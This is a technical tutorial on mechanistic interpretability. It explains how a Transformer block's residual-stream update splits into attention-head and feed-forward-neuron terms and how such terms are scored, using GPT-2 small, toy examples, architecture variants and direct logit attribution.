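# Attributing a Transformer block's output to attention heads and feed-forward neurons, and interpreting those components

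## What a Transformer block adds to the residual stream

Nearly all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks called Transformers. A Transformer consists mainly of a stack of blocks. For every word or word-piece of the text, a block takes in a list of numbers, computes a second list of the same length, and adds the second to the first. The second list is produced by attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and feed-forward neurons, which work on one place at a time. Because their contributions are added together, a researcher can divide the block's output into one piece for each head and one for each neuron, then study how each piece affects the model's prediction of the next word. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, uses this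 division constantly.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the standard examples in interpretability, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix holds a vector, or ordered list of numbers, for each token, and in GPT-2 small each vector has 768 numbers. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point out that recent models mostly use rotary embeddings instead, which act inside the attention computation and don't change the embedding vector.

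From here on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and blocks change it only by adding to it. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a block. The block then takes two steps:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}\big(N_1(x_1),\dots,N_1(x_i)\big)$$

$$x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}\big(N_2(x_i^{\text{mid}})\big)$$

Attn is the attention sublayer, FFN is the feed-forward sublayer (many papers say MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are normalisation steps that rescale their input. The block's update, $x_i^{\text{out}} - x_i$, is the sum of the attention output and the feed-forward output. The two outputs are separate terms in this sum, but the feed-forward computation depends on the attention output because its input includes what attention has just added at that position.

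Every block in the stack works the same way, so after $L$ blocks

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(a_i^{(\ell)} + f_i^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $a_i^{(\ell)}$ and $f_i^{(\ell)}$ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of block $\ell$. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, and its final vector at any position is therefore a sum of exactly 25 vectors. (Usage varies. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call each sublayer a block of its own, and other papers say "layer" for the pair.)

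This view of the Transformer comes mainly from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every sublayer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, and that result stays there unless a later sublayer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues did not claim that all of this was new, and image-recognition networks had used residual connections for years. Their analysis covered toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward sublayers, and they left normalisation out of the equations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same sum and notes that leaving out normalisation is an approximation. The sum holds for a model of any size, but that does not establish how much it explains.

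### Attention heads

Only the attention sublayer moves information between positions. It contains several heads that run in parallel; GPT-2 small has 12 in each block, 144 in all. A head owns four learned matrices. Its query matrix turns the normalised stream at the current position $i$ into a short vector $q_i$, and its key matrix turns the normalised stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ into a vector $k_j$. In GPT-2 small these short vectors have 64 numbers. The head compares query with keys by dot product and converts the results into attention weights:

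$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\big)}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_h}\big)},$$

with $d_h$ the length of the short vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Positions after $i$ get no weight, since the model's task is to predict text that it has not yet received. The value matrix, meanwhile, turns the stream at each position into a third short vector $v_j$. The head takes the average of the $v_j$ under the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and its output matrix $W_O$ expands that average back to full length:

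$$\text{head}_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The attention sublayer's output is the sum of these head outputs, plus a fixed bias vector in models that have one. Elhage and colleagues stressed that which positions a head reads from is separable from what content it moves, so the two can be studied separately.

### Feed-forward neurons

The feed-forward sublayer treats each position separately. For a normalised input $z$ it computes

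$$\text{FFN}(z) = W_{\text{out}}\,g\big(W_{\text{in}}\,z + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}} .$$

The input projection $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, typically to four times its length. In GPT-2 small, it expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072. The activation function $g$ then acts on each number separately. ReLU, the simplest common choice, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; GPT-2 uses a smoother curve of similar shape. The output projection $W_{\text{out}}$ returns the vector to its original length. A neuron is one coordinate of the expanded vector after $g$ has acted on it. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across all its blocks.

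We single out those coordinates rather than the 768 coordinates of the residual stream because $g$ acts on them one at a time, so the choice of axes affects the computation. No such step picks out axes in the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would give a model with the same behaviour.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, motivated their study of feed-forward sublayers by noting that these hold about two-thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters. They read each neuron as a pair. Its input weights are a key, which the sublayer compares with the incoming vector, and its output weights are a value, which the sublayer adds in proportion to the match. The formula is the same as that of an older design, the neural memory, except that a neural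 memory normalises its match scores to sum to 1. Without that constraint, hundreds of neurons in a feed-forward sublayer can be strongly active together, or hardly any. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) treats the feed-forward output as an update to the stream and divides it into one sub-update per neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a version with the bias terms written out. The algebra holds whatever the keys match, but the word "memory" also suggests that a neuron stores something recognisable, which only experiments can support.

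Newer models change how the attention and feed-forward sublayers compute their outputs, but they still add those outputs to the residual stream. In Llama 3, for instance, several heads share keys and values, and the feed-forward neurons have an extra gate. DeepSeek-V3 replaces one feed-forward sublayer with many and selects a few of them for each token.

### Normalisation

Residual vectors can grow as outputs pile up, and normalisation keeps the inputs to each sublayer on a steady scale. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

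$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}\odot\gamma,\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k^2},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector, $\gamma$ is a learned list of scales and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Early Transformers normalised the output of each sublayer, whereas modern ones normalise the input. The equations above use this modern arrangement, called pre-norm. It rescales only the copy of the stream that enters the sublayer, so the stream itself keeps its raw values and the sum of updates stays exact.

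Normalisation before each sublayer, however, means that one component's write can weaken the contributions of all the others without cancelling any of them. For example, if a stream has just two numbers, $(1, 7)$, its root mean square is $\sqrt{(1+49)/2}=5$ and, ignoring the learned scale, the next sublayer receives $(0.2, 1.4)$. If a head then adds $(6, 10)$, the stream becomes $(7, 17)$ and the divisor rises to $\sqrt{(49+289)/2}=13$. The original $(1, 7)$ is still in the stream, but its contribution to the next sublayer's input shrinks to about $(0.08, 0.54)$.

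### From the final vector to a prediction

After the last block, the model applies one more normalisation, $N_f$, to the residual vector and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $u_w$ with the normalised vector is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

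The running example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which English readers expect to continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this sentence and thousands with the same structure to trace a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They named the task indirect object identification because the right answer is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 splits the prompt into 14 tokens and predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last one, "to".

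The quantity to explain is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

$$D = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})\cdot N_f\big(x_{14}^{(L)}\big).$$

A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Such a shift cancels in the logit difference $D$, and "Mary" is $e^D$ times as likely as "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of cases. These figures describe the full set of prompts, not this one sentence.

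The model's success depends on "John" being repeated. Adding a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time reduced the mean difference to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of prompts. An extra mention of the subject instead raised the difference slightly, to 3.64.

The logit difference $D$ doesn't measure how likely the model is to predict a name at all. A head that makes names in general more likely at this point, raising the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, would add nothing to $D$. It would still matter a good deal to the prediction, since the correct name had a mean probability of only 49%, leaving about half for other tokens.

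### Three questions about a head or neuron

A head's "importance" can mean three things. Its contribution is its share of the logit difference in an unaltered run. Its effect is the change in the logit difference when a researcher alters the head's output. Its function is what it does across multiple prompts, such as copying an earlier name.

A component can make a large contribution but have little effect when it is replaced. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads that write most strongly towards the correct name with averages from other sentences, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A component can also have a large effect while contributing little itself. In a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that replacing the outputs of some early layers changed the final logits a great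 deal, although those outputs hardly pointed towards the predicted token. Knowing a component's usual function may not be enough to predict how a model uses it on a particular prompt, and measuring its effect on that prompt may not reveal its usual function. For example, earlier work had found that induction heads continue repeated sequences: after "A B … A" they promote "B". Two of them also matter for the Mary and John prompts, where their output gives later heads the position of the first "John".

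### Direct, indirect and total effect

"Effect" itself needs dividing, because an altered component can act on the output straight through the residual stream or by way of later components that read what it wrote. Let $a$ be a component's original output and $a'$ the replacement. Let $m$ stand for the original outputs of all later components, and $m'$ for the outputs they produce once $a'$ is in place. Write $D(a, m)$ for the resulting logit difference. Then

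$$\text{total} = D(a', m') - D(a, m)$$

$$\text{direct} = D(a', m) - D(a, m)$$

$$\text{indirect} = D(a, m') - D(a, m)$$

To measure the direct effect, the researcher freezes the later components at the values they took in the original run. For example, if $D = a + b$ and a later component computes $b = 1 + a/2$, then $a = 2$ gives $b = 2$ and $D = 4$. Setting $a$ to 0 with $b$ frozen at 2 lowers $D$ to 2, a direct effect of −2. Keeping $a$ at 2 but giving $b$ the value 1, which it takes when $a = 0$, lowers $D$ to 3, an indirect effect of −1. Setting $a$ to 0 and recomputing $b$ lowers $D$ to 1, a total effect of −3.

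The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this example, but they do not always. If $D$ were the product $a \times b$, the same replacement would give a direct effect of −4, an indirect effect of −2 and a total of −4. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) attributes this mismatch to the definition of the indirect effect. Measuring the indirect effect with the component already altered, as $D(a', m') - D(a', m)$, makes the two effects add up to the total in every model, because the middle term cancels. Under the definition in the equations above, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) also adopts, they are guaranteed to add up in linear models but did so only approximately in GPT-2 small. Logits are a sum of writes apart from the final normalisation, so freezing that normalisation's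 scale makes the two definitions agree for logits.

Freezing the final scale also connects a component's effect with its contribution. McGrath and colleagues show that the component's direct effect on a logit is then the score of its new output minus the score of its old one. Replacing the output with zeros therefore gives a direct effect equal to the contribution with its sign reversed. Any further difference between the contribution and the total effect must come from later components or from the change in the final scale.

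Only a component that writes at the last token can directly affect the next-token logits. A head that writes at the second "John" has zero direct effect on $D$, however large its write, and can affect $D$ only if a later head moves the information to the last token, "to".

Papers also define "direct effect" differently. McGrath and colleagues freeze everything after the altered component. Wang and colleagues freeze the other attention heads but let the feed-forward sublayers recompute, so their measure of a head's direct effect includes its influence through later neurons. Direct effects from the two papers can't be compared without checking which components were frozen.

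## Splitting a block's update into head and neuron terms

To score a head or a neuron, a researcher first needs the vector that component adds to the residual stream. Deriving these vectors takes a few lines of algebra, but most code never computes them separately because one large matrix multiplication is faster than many small ones.

### One term per head, and one per source position

At position $i$, each head $h$ produces a short vector $r_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h$, the weighted average of its value vectors. The usual code joins these short vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a single output projection. In GPT-2 small, 12 vectors of 64 numbers make one vector of 768, and the projection is a 768 × 768 matrix. Its first 64 columns only ever multiply numbers from the first head, the next 64 columns only numbers from the second, and so on. Cutting the matrix into 12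 strips gives each head its own output matrix $W_O^h$, and the product becomes a sum:

$$W_O\,[\,r_i^1;\dots;r_i^H\,]=\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^h\,r_i^h .$$

Elhage and colleagues used this identity to treat heads as components that run independently and add their results. In *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) applied it to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, counting the embedding, each head and each feed-forward sublayer as one term. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 32 blocks of 32 heads, has 1,057 terms.

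A head's write splits again, because the average inside it is itself a sum:

$$W_O^h\,r_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^h\,W_O^h W_V^h\,N_1(x_j).$$

In the Mary and John prompt, a head's write at the final "to" is therefore a sum of 14 vectors, one per token, and a researcher can isolate the one that the head carries over from "Mary". In this formula, the attention weights are fixed at their values for this prompt. Replacing "Mary" with another name would change the value vector at that position and usually the weight on every other token too, since the weights have to sum to 1. The split is exact for this run, but it doesn't predict what would happen in a different one.

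### One term per neuron

For the feed-forward sublayer, multiplying a matrix by a vector already means adding up the matrix's columns in the proportions that the vector gives. If $w_k^{\text{out}}$ is column $k$ of the output projection, then

$$\text{FFN}(z)=\sum_k a_k\,w_k^{\text{out}}+b_{\text{out}},\qquad a_k=g\big(w_k^{\text{in}}\cdot z+b_k^{\text{in}}\big).$$

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, and only the coefficient $a_k$ changes from one token to the next. With ReLU, $a_k$ is never negative. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function with a minimum of about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron can subtract at most about 0.17 times its output vector.

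Gated neurons behave differently. Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector and an "up" vector, and multiplies the two readings together:

$$a_k=\text{Swish}\big(w_k^{\text{gate}}\cdot z\big)\,\big(w_k^{\text{up}}\cdot z\big),\qquad \text{Swish}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The sum over neurons keeps its form in SwiGLU models, and Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) write it out alongside the sum over heads in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. But Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, and then it subtracts its output vector from the stream. For example, if the gate reading is 2 and the up reading is −3, Swish gives about 1.76 and the activation is about −5.3. Swish is itself slightly negative when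 the gate reading is slightly negative, so the activation then has the opposite sign to the up reading. With a gate reading of −1, an up reading of 4 gives about −1.1 and an up reading of −4 gives about +1.1. Anyone who describes a SwiGLU neuron by the tokens that its output vector promotes has to check the sign of its activation first, because on some inputs the neuron suppresses those tokens.

### A toy block

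A small example block has a stream of two numbers, two heads, two ReLU neurons, no biases and no normalisation. The input is $(1,0)$. Head A adds $(2,1)$ and head B adds $(-1,1)$, so the stream after attention is $(2,2)$.

Neuron 1 has input weights $(1,0)$. Their dot product with $(2,2)$ is 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 2. Neuron 2 has input weights $(0,0.25)$, so its activation is 0.5.

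| Term | Calculation | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | given | (1, 0) |
| Head A | given | (2, 1) |
| Head B | given | (−1, 1) |
| Neuron 1 | 2 × (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 × (2, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Output | sum of the above | (5, 2) |

The block's update is its output minus its input, $(4,2)$. The feed-forward part is $(3,0)$, whose second coordinate is zero because the two neurons contribute −2 and +2, which cancel. Cancellations like this are the main reason to examine individual heads and neurons instead of whole sublayers. How much each term counts depends on the direction in which we score it.

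Although the table lists heads and neurons side by side, the neurons read $(2,2)$, which already contains what the heads wrote. Neuron 1's reading of 2 is the sum of 1 from the input, 2 from head A and −1 from head B. Neuron 2 gets nothing from the input and 0.25 from each head, and without both heads it would write nothing. The split still assigns all of $(1,2)$ to neuron 2, because neuron 2 is the component that added it. This bookkeeping convention is reasonable as long as nobody takes the neuron terms to be independent of the head terms.

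Elhage and colleagues gave the same breakdown of a neuron's input for a one-layer model without normalisation. The breakdown doesn't extend past the activation function, because a nonlinear function of a sum generally isn't the sum of the function applied to each part. In a real block, the neurons also depend on the heads through normalisation, since a head that increases the norm of the residual stream shrinks every other term in their input.

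### Where the biases go

A bias is a fixed vector that the model adds whatever the text, and it's often unclear which component it should belong to. Value biases are the awkward case. If a head adds $b_V^h$ to each of its value vectors, then, because the attention weights sum to 1, the head's write always includes the same vector $W_O^h b_V^h$ wherever the head attends. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of an open-source library for interpretability research, moves all of these constants into one bias for the whole sublayer:

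$$b_O'=b_O+\sum_h W_O^h\,b_V^h .$$

Each head's write can include its value bias, or the bias can be a separate term. The choice changes the write by a constant but leaves the total the same. Two people can therefore report different writes for the same GPT-2 head and both have an exact sum.

Key biases drop out altogether in models like GPT-2, as Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of bias terms in dot-product attention*, proved. A key bias adds $q_i\cdot b_K$ to the score of every source position, and softmax ignores a number added to all its inputs. (With rotary embeddings this no longer holds in general. The model rotates the biased key by an amount that depends on its position, so the added number differs from one source to the next.) Query biases affect the attention weights and need no term of their own. Likewise a neuron's input bias is already inside its activation.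 The feed-forward output bias gets its own term, and the complete split reads

$$x_i^{\text{out}}-x_i=\sum_h W_O^h\,r_i^h+\sum_k a_k\,w_k^{\text{out}}+b_O'+b_{\text{out}},$$

with the value biases now counted in $b_O'$ and left out of $r_i^h$. For each block of GPT-2 small this comes to 12 heads, 3,072 neurons and two biases, or 3,086 vectors at every position.

### Checking that the terms rebuild the update

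One can check the split by recording the residual stream just before and just after the block and comparing the difference with the sum of all the terms. The two should agree up to rounding error, which is far smaller in 32-bit arithmetic than in the 16-bit formats that large models usually run in. Checking one sublayer at a time makes a mistake easier to find. If the gap is the same vector on every prompt, a bias is probably missing. If the rebuilt update has the right direction but the wrong length, the likely cause is a scaling factor, perhaps from one of the architecture variants below.

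A correct total doesn't prove that the labels are right, because swapping two heads' names leaves the sum unchanged. A useful check is to set one head's short vector to zero just before the output projection and confirm that the attention output falls by exactly the write labeled with that head's name.

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) documents a function that returns the stream broken down by individual head and neuron, and warns that keeping track of indexes and dimensions is the biggest source of bugs. When the library processes the weights of a model with LayerNorm, by default it subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the stream. LayerNorm would have removed that mean anyway, so the predictions don't change, but head A's write of $(2,1)$ would become $(0.5,-0.5)$. Raw writes from two toolkits are comparable only if both made the same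 edits to the weights.

### What is arbitrary in the split

A vector can be written as an exact sum in many ways, so exactness alone does not make the terms meaningful components. For example, the toy update $(4,2)$ also equals $(100,0)+(-96,2)$, but those two vectors are arbitrary. Splitting the update into heads and neurons is better justified because the model's computation separates them. Each head has its own attention weights, and the activation function acts on each neuron by itself. This reasoning does not justify dividing a head into smaller parts.

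The 64 coordinates inside a GPT-2 head are the ones that training happened to settle on. Multiply the head's value matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and its output matrix by the inverse, and the write is the same as before:

$$\big(W_O^h M^{-1}\big)\big(M W_V^h\big)=W_O^h W_V^h .$$

Suppose a head has only two internal coordinates, its short vector is $(3,4)$, and the columns of its output matrix are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first coordinate writes $(3,0)$ and the second writes $(0,4)$. If we rotate the coordinates so that the short vector becomes $(5,0)$, the first column of the output matrix becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. The first coordinate then writes all of $(3,4)$ and the second writes nothing, though the head still writes the same vector.

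*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits attention more finely than by head. It divides the attention output into one term per internal coordinate, called an attention neuron, and ranks these terms together across the whole sublayer. The terms add up exactly to the attention output. But rotating the coordinates within each head could change the ranking while leaving the model's outputs the same on every text, so the ranking depends partly on how the weights are written down. The terms for feed-forward neurons don't have this problem.

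Bento and Seabra (2026) ran into the same asymmetry in *GaugeQuant* while trying to store model weights in 4 bits. Rounding does less damage in some coordinate systems than in others, so they trained rotations to find good ones. For Llama 2 7B at normal precision, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.08 with or without the rotations. With 4-bit weights, it was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without. The rotations inside the heads could be merged into the value and output matrices, so they added no computation when the model ran. The neuron rotation could not be merged, because Swish acts on each neuron separately, and rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. It had to stay in the running model as an extra multiplication, which added between 3.2 and 5.1% to the running time of a feed-forward sublayer at the dimensions of Llama 2 7B.

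Elhage and colleagues say that a space has a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with its coordinate axes. They list feed-forward activations and attention patterns as having one, but not queries, keys, values, head outputs or the residual stream. However, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that trained models develop a privileged basis in the residual stream anyway. Earlier work attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because its updates depend on the choice of axes. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents one thing, since a feature may still be spread over several neurons.

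Even the size of a neuron's activation is arbitrary. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output vector by the same number changes its activation but not its write. If we do this to neuron 2 in the toy block with a factor of 4, its activation rises from 0.5 to 2, equal to neuron 1's, and its output vector shrinks to $(0.5,1)$, but its write is still $(1,2)$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the equivalent for SwiGLU, which rescales the up weights and the output vector and leaves the gate unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze observe that the factor can even be −1, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is meaningless without its output vector. GELU doesn't allow exact rescaling, but ranking GPT-2's neurons by activation alone would still be a poor idea because it ignores the length of their output vectors.

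Queries and keys have a similar freedom, though rotary embeddings remove most of it. In GPT-2, any invertible linear change to a head's queries leaves the attention scores unchanged if the keys undergo the opposite change. Rotary embeddings rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on position, so only changes that commute with these rotations still leave the scores unchanged. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that, for a head size of 128, this reduces the number of free parameters in the change from 128² = 16,384 to 128. Rotary embeddings aren't applied to the values, so the freedom there is unaffected.

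### What changes in current architectures

Llama 3 shares keys and values among heads, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. The 8-billion-parameter version has 32 query heads in each block but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each set serves four heads. The split still has 32 head terms, because every head has its own queries, attention weights and strip of the output projection. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) transplants the weights of single heads from one model to another, but it moves only the query and output weights, because moving the shared key and value weights would also alter the other heads in the group. The heads in a group also share one arbitrary choice of coordinates for their values, so when Bento and Seabra rotate the values, they must use the same rotation for every head in the group.

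GPT-J and the Pythia models run their two sublayers in parallel. Attention and feed-forward both read the stream as it enters the block, and the model adds both results to it:

$$x_i^{\text{out}}=x_i+\text{Attn}\big(N_1(x_1),\dots,N_1(x_i)\big)+\text{FFN}\big(N_2(x_i)\big).$$

In a parallel block, the neuron terms don't depend on the same block's heads. If the toy block were parallel, its neurons would read $(1,0)$ instead of $(2,2)$. Neuron 1 would write $(1,-1)$, neuron 2 would write nothing, and the output would be $(3,1)$.

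Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalise what comes out of a sublayer before adding it to the stream. The Gemma models normalise the input too, while OLMo 2 normalises only the output. Either way the stream is still a plain sum of updates, but a head's write now has to include the extra step:

$$\text{write}_i^h=\frac{\gamma\odot W_O^h r_i^h}{\sigma\big(\sum_{h'}W_O^{h'}r_i^{h'}\big)} .$$

The divisor depends on every head in the sublayer, so each head's contribution now depends on the others, and doubling all their raw outputs would leave the normalized result unchanged. The same is true of neurons. With this step in the toy block (and the learned scales set to 1), the feed-forward sum $(3,0)$ has a root mean square of about 2.12, and neuron 1's write shrinks from $(2,-2)$ to about $(0.94,-0.94)$. If neuron 2 were inactive, the divisor would be 2 and neuron 1 would write $(1,-1)$. Code written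 for Llama that skips this factor will fail the rebuilding check.

In mixture-of-experts models, a router selects which feed-forward networks, or experts, process each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 routed experts plus one that is always on, and Mixtral 8x7B uses 2 of 8. If the router gives expert $e$ the weight $p_e$, neuron $k$ of that expert contributes $p_e\,a_{e,k}\,w_{e,k}^{\text{out}}$. Neurons in experts that the router didn't select contribute exactly zero. A ReLU neuron also contributes zero when its pre-activation isn't positive, so a table of contributions needs to record the routing to distinguish the two cases.

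Some newer models, Qwen3-Next among them, put a gate on attention as well. The model multiplies each head's short vector by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the stream at the current position, before the output projection:

$$\text{write}_i^h=W_O^h\Big(s_i^h\odot\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h\Big).$$

Since the gate $s_i^h$ is the same for every source position, the head's output is still a sum over sources. But the gate scales the value bias differently at each token, so that bias no longer adds a constant and can't be folded into the sublayer's bias. Rotating the head's coordinates still leaves the output unchanged if the gate has one number for the whole head, but can change it if the gate has a separate number for each coordinate, as in Qwen3-Next. A gate of the second kind gives the inside of the head a privileged basis, which makes a split by single coordinates easier to defend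 there than in GPT-2.

Hyper-connections alter the residual stream itself. The model keeps several copies of the stream, say $n$ of them, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$. Each sublayer reads a learned mixture of the copies, computes its output $y$, and returns

$$X'=MX+\beta\,y^{\top},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much of the output goes into each copy and $M$ mixes the copies with one another. The output $y$ still splits into heads or neurons as before. The trouble comes afterwards, because a write no longer stays where the sublayer put it. With two copies and $\beta=(1,0.5)$, a write $w$ enters as $w$ in the first copy and $0.5w$ in the second. If the next sublayer mixes with

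$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

the copies then hold $0.9w$ and $0.55w$, and their total has slipped from $1.5w$ to $1.45w$ without any component having cancelled anything. DeepSeek's variant, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, makes every row and column of $M$ sum to 1, which keeps that total fixed. An exact sum for the final vector still exists in both versions, but each term has to pass through all the later mixing matrices to reach it. Some versions also compute $M$ from the stream, in which case the matrices must be frozen at their values from the original run, as with attention weights.

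## Scoring each term against a direction

In GPT-2 small, each head and each neuron writes a vector of 768 numbers. To rank these vectors, a researcher has to reduce each one to a single score. The score can measure the vector's size, its agreement with the rest of the block, or its support for a particular next token. In the toy block, each of these scores ranks a different component first.

### The length of a write

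The simplest score is the vector's length, or norm, $\|v\|=\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}$. In the toy block, neuron 1 has the largest norm at 2.83, followed by head A and neuron 2 at 2.24 each and head B at 1.41.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed judging a token's importance to a head by the norm of its weighted vector instead of by its attention weight alone. A head sums $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ over source positions, where $f$ is the value and output transformation, so a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output. They measured $\|\alpha f(x)\|$ in BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads put large weights on the separator, a marker that its input format places after each paragraph, but the vectors they took from it were short. The rank correlation between $\alpha$ and $\|f(x)\|$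 was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits an earlier hypothesis that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to collect. $\|f(x)\|$ was also smaller for common words, a pattern the attention weights didn't show.

The norm ignores direction, though, so two large writes that cancel each other both score highly. It can also change without affecting any prediction. In a LayerNorm model, for example, subtracting the mean from head A's write would cut its norm from 2.24 to 0.71.

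### Projection onto the update

A second score asks how far a write points the same way as the whole update. If $\Delta=\sum_j v_j$ is the update, the score is the length of $v_j$'s shadow on it:

$$e_j=\frac{v_j\cdot\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \sum_j e_j=\frac{\Delta\cdot\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}=\|\Delta\| .$$

The scores add up exactly to the update's length. In the toy block the update is $(4,2)$, with length 4.47, and the scores are 2.24 for head A, −0.45 for head B, 0.89 for neuron 1 and 1.79 for neuron 2. Head A now has the highest score, and neuron 1 has dropped to third.

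The scores depend on which update we use. If we score each component against its own sublayer's output instead of the block's total update, head B's score changes from −0.45 to +0.45, and neuron 1 overtakes neuron 2, with scores of 2 and 1. Head B's output points partly along the attention sublayer's output, $(1,2)$, but adding the neurons' $(3,0)$ turns the total away from head B's direction.

Part of every score comes from the component's own length, since $v_j\cdot\Delta$ includes $\|v_j\|^2$. Neuron 1's 0.89 consists of 1.79 from its own length and −0.89 from its dot products with the other writes. If all the writes were orthogonal, this score would rank them exactly as the norm does.

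For small changes, the projection also gives the rate at which the update's length changes as we scale a write. Increasing neuron 1's write by 1% lengthens the update by about 0.009, which matches its score, but deleting the write leaves $(2,4)$, which is the same length as the original update.

### Direct logit attribution

Neither score so far refers to what the model predicts. Direct logit attribution scores a write along the direction that the model itself uses to compare tokens. The final vector $x$ is a sum of writes, and with the divisor $\sigma(x)$ of the final RMSNorm frozen, every remaining step is linear. Each write $v$ therefore has its own share of the difference between the logits of tokens $w$ and $w'$:

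$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{(u_w-u_{w'})\cdot(\gamma\odot v)}{\sigma(x)} .$$

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, uses the single-token version and checks on every run that the scores add up to the real logit. LayerNorm also requires subtracting each write's mean and counting the learned shift as an extra term. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a fixed-scale LayerNorm version whose terms add up approximately to the logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ignores the normalisation, on the grounds that RMSNorm acts much like a rescaling at each step. Dropping $\sigma(x)$ distorts comparisons between prompts but can't change the ranking at one position, because $\sigma(x)$ divides every term there equally. Dropping the gain $\gamma$ can change even that ranking, because $\gamma$ stretches some coordinates more than others.

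Suppose the toy block is the last in its model, every gain is 1, and the unembedding vectors are $(3,2)$ for "Mary" and $(3,1)$ for "John". Their difference is $(0,1)$. The final vector $(5,2)$ has a root mean square of 3.808, so each write's score is its second coordinate divided by 3.808. Each head scores 0.263, neuron 1 scores −0.525, neuron 2 scores 0.525, and the input scores zero. The scores sum to 0.525, which is the logit difference. Neuron 2 now ranks first, and neuron 1, which has the longest write, ranks last.

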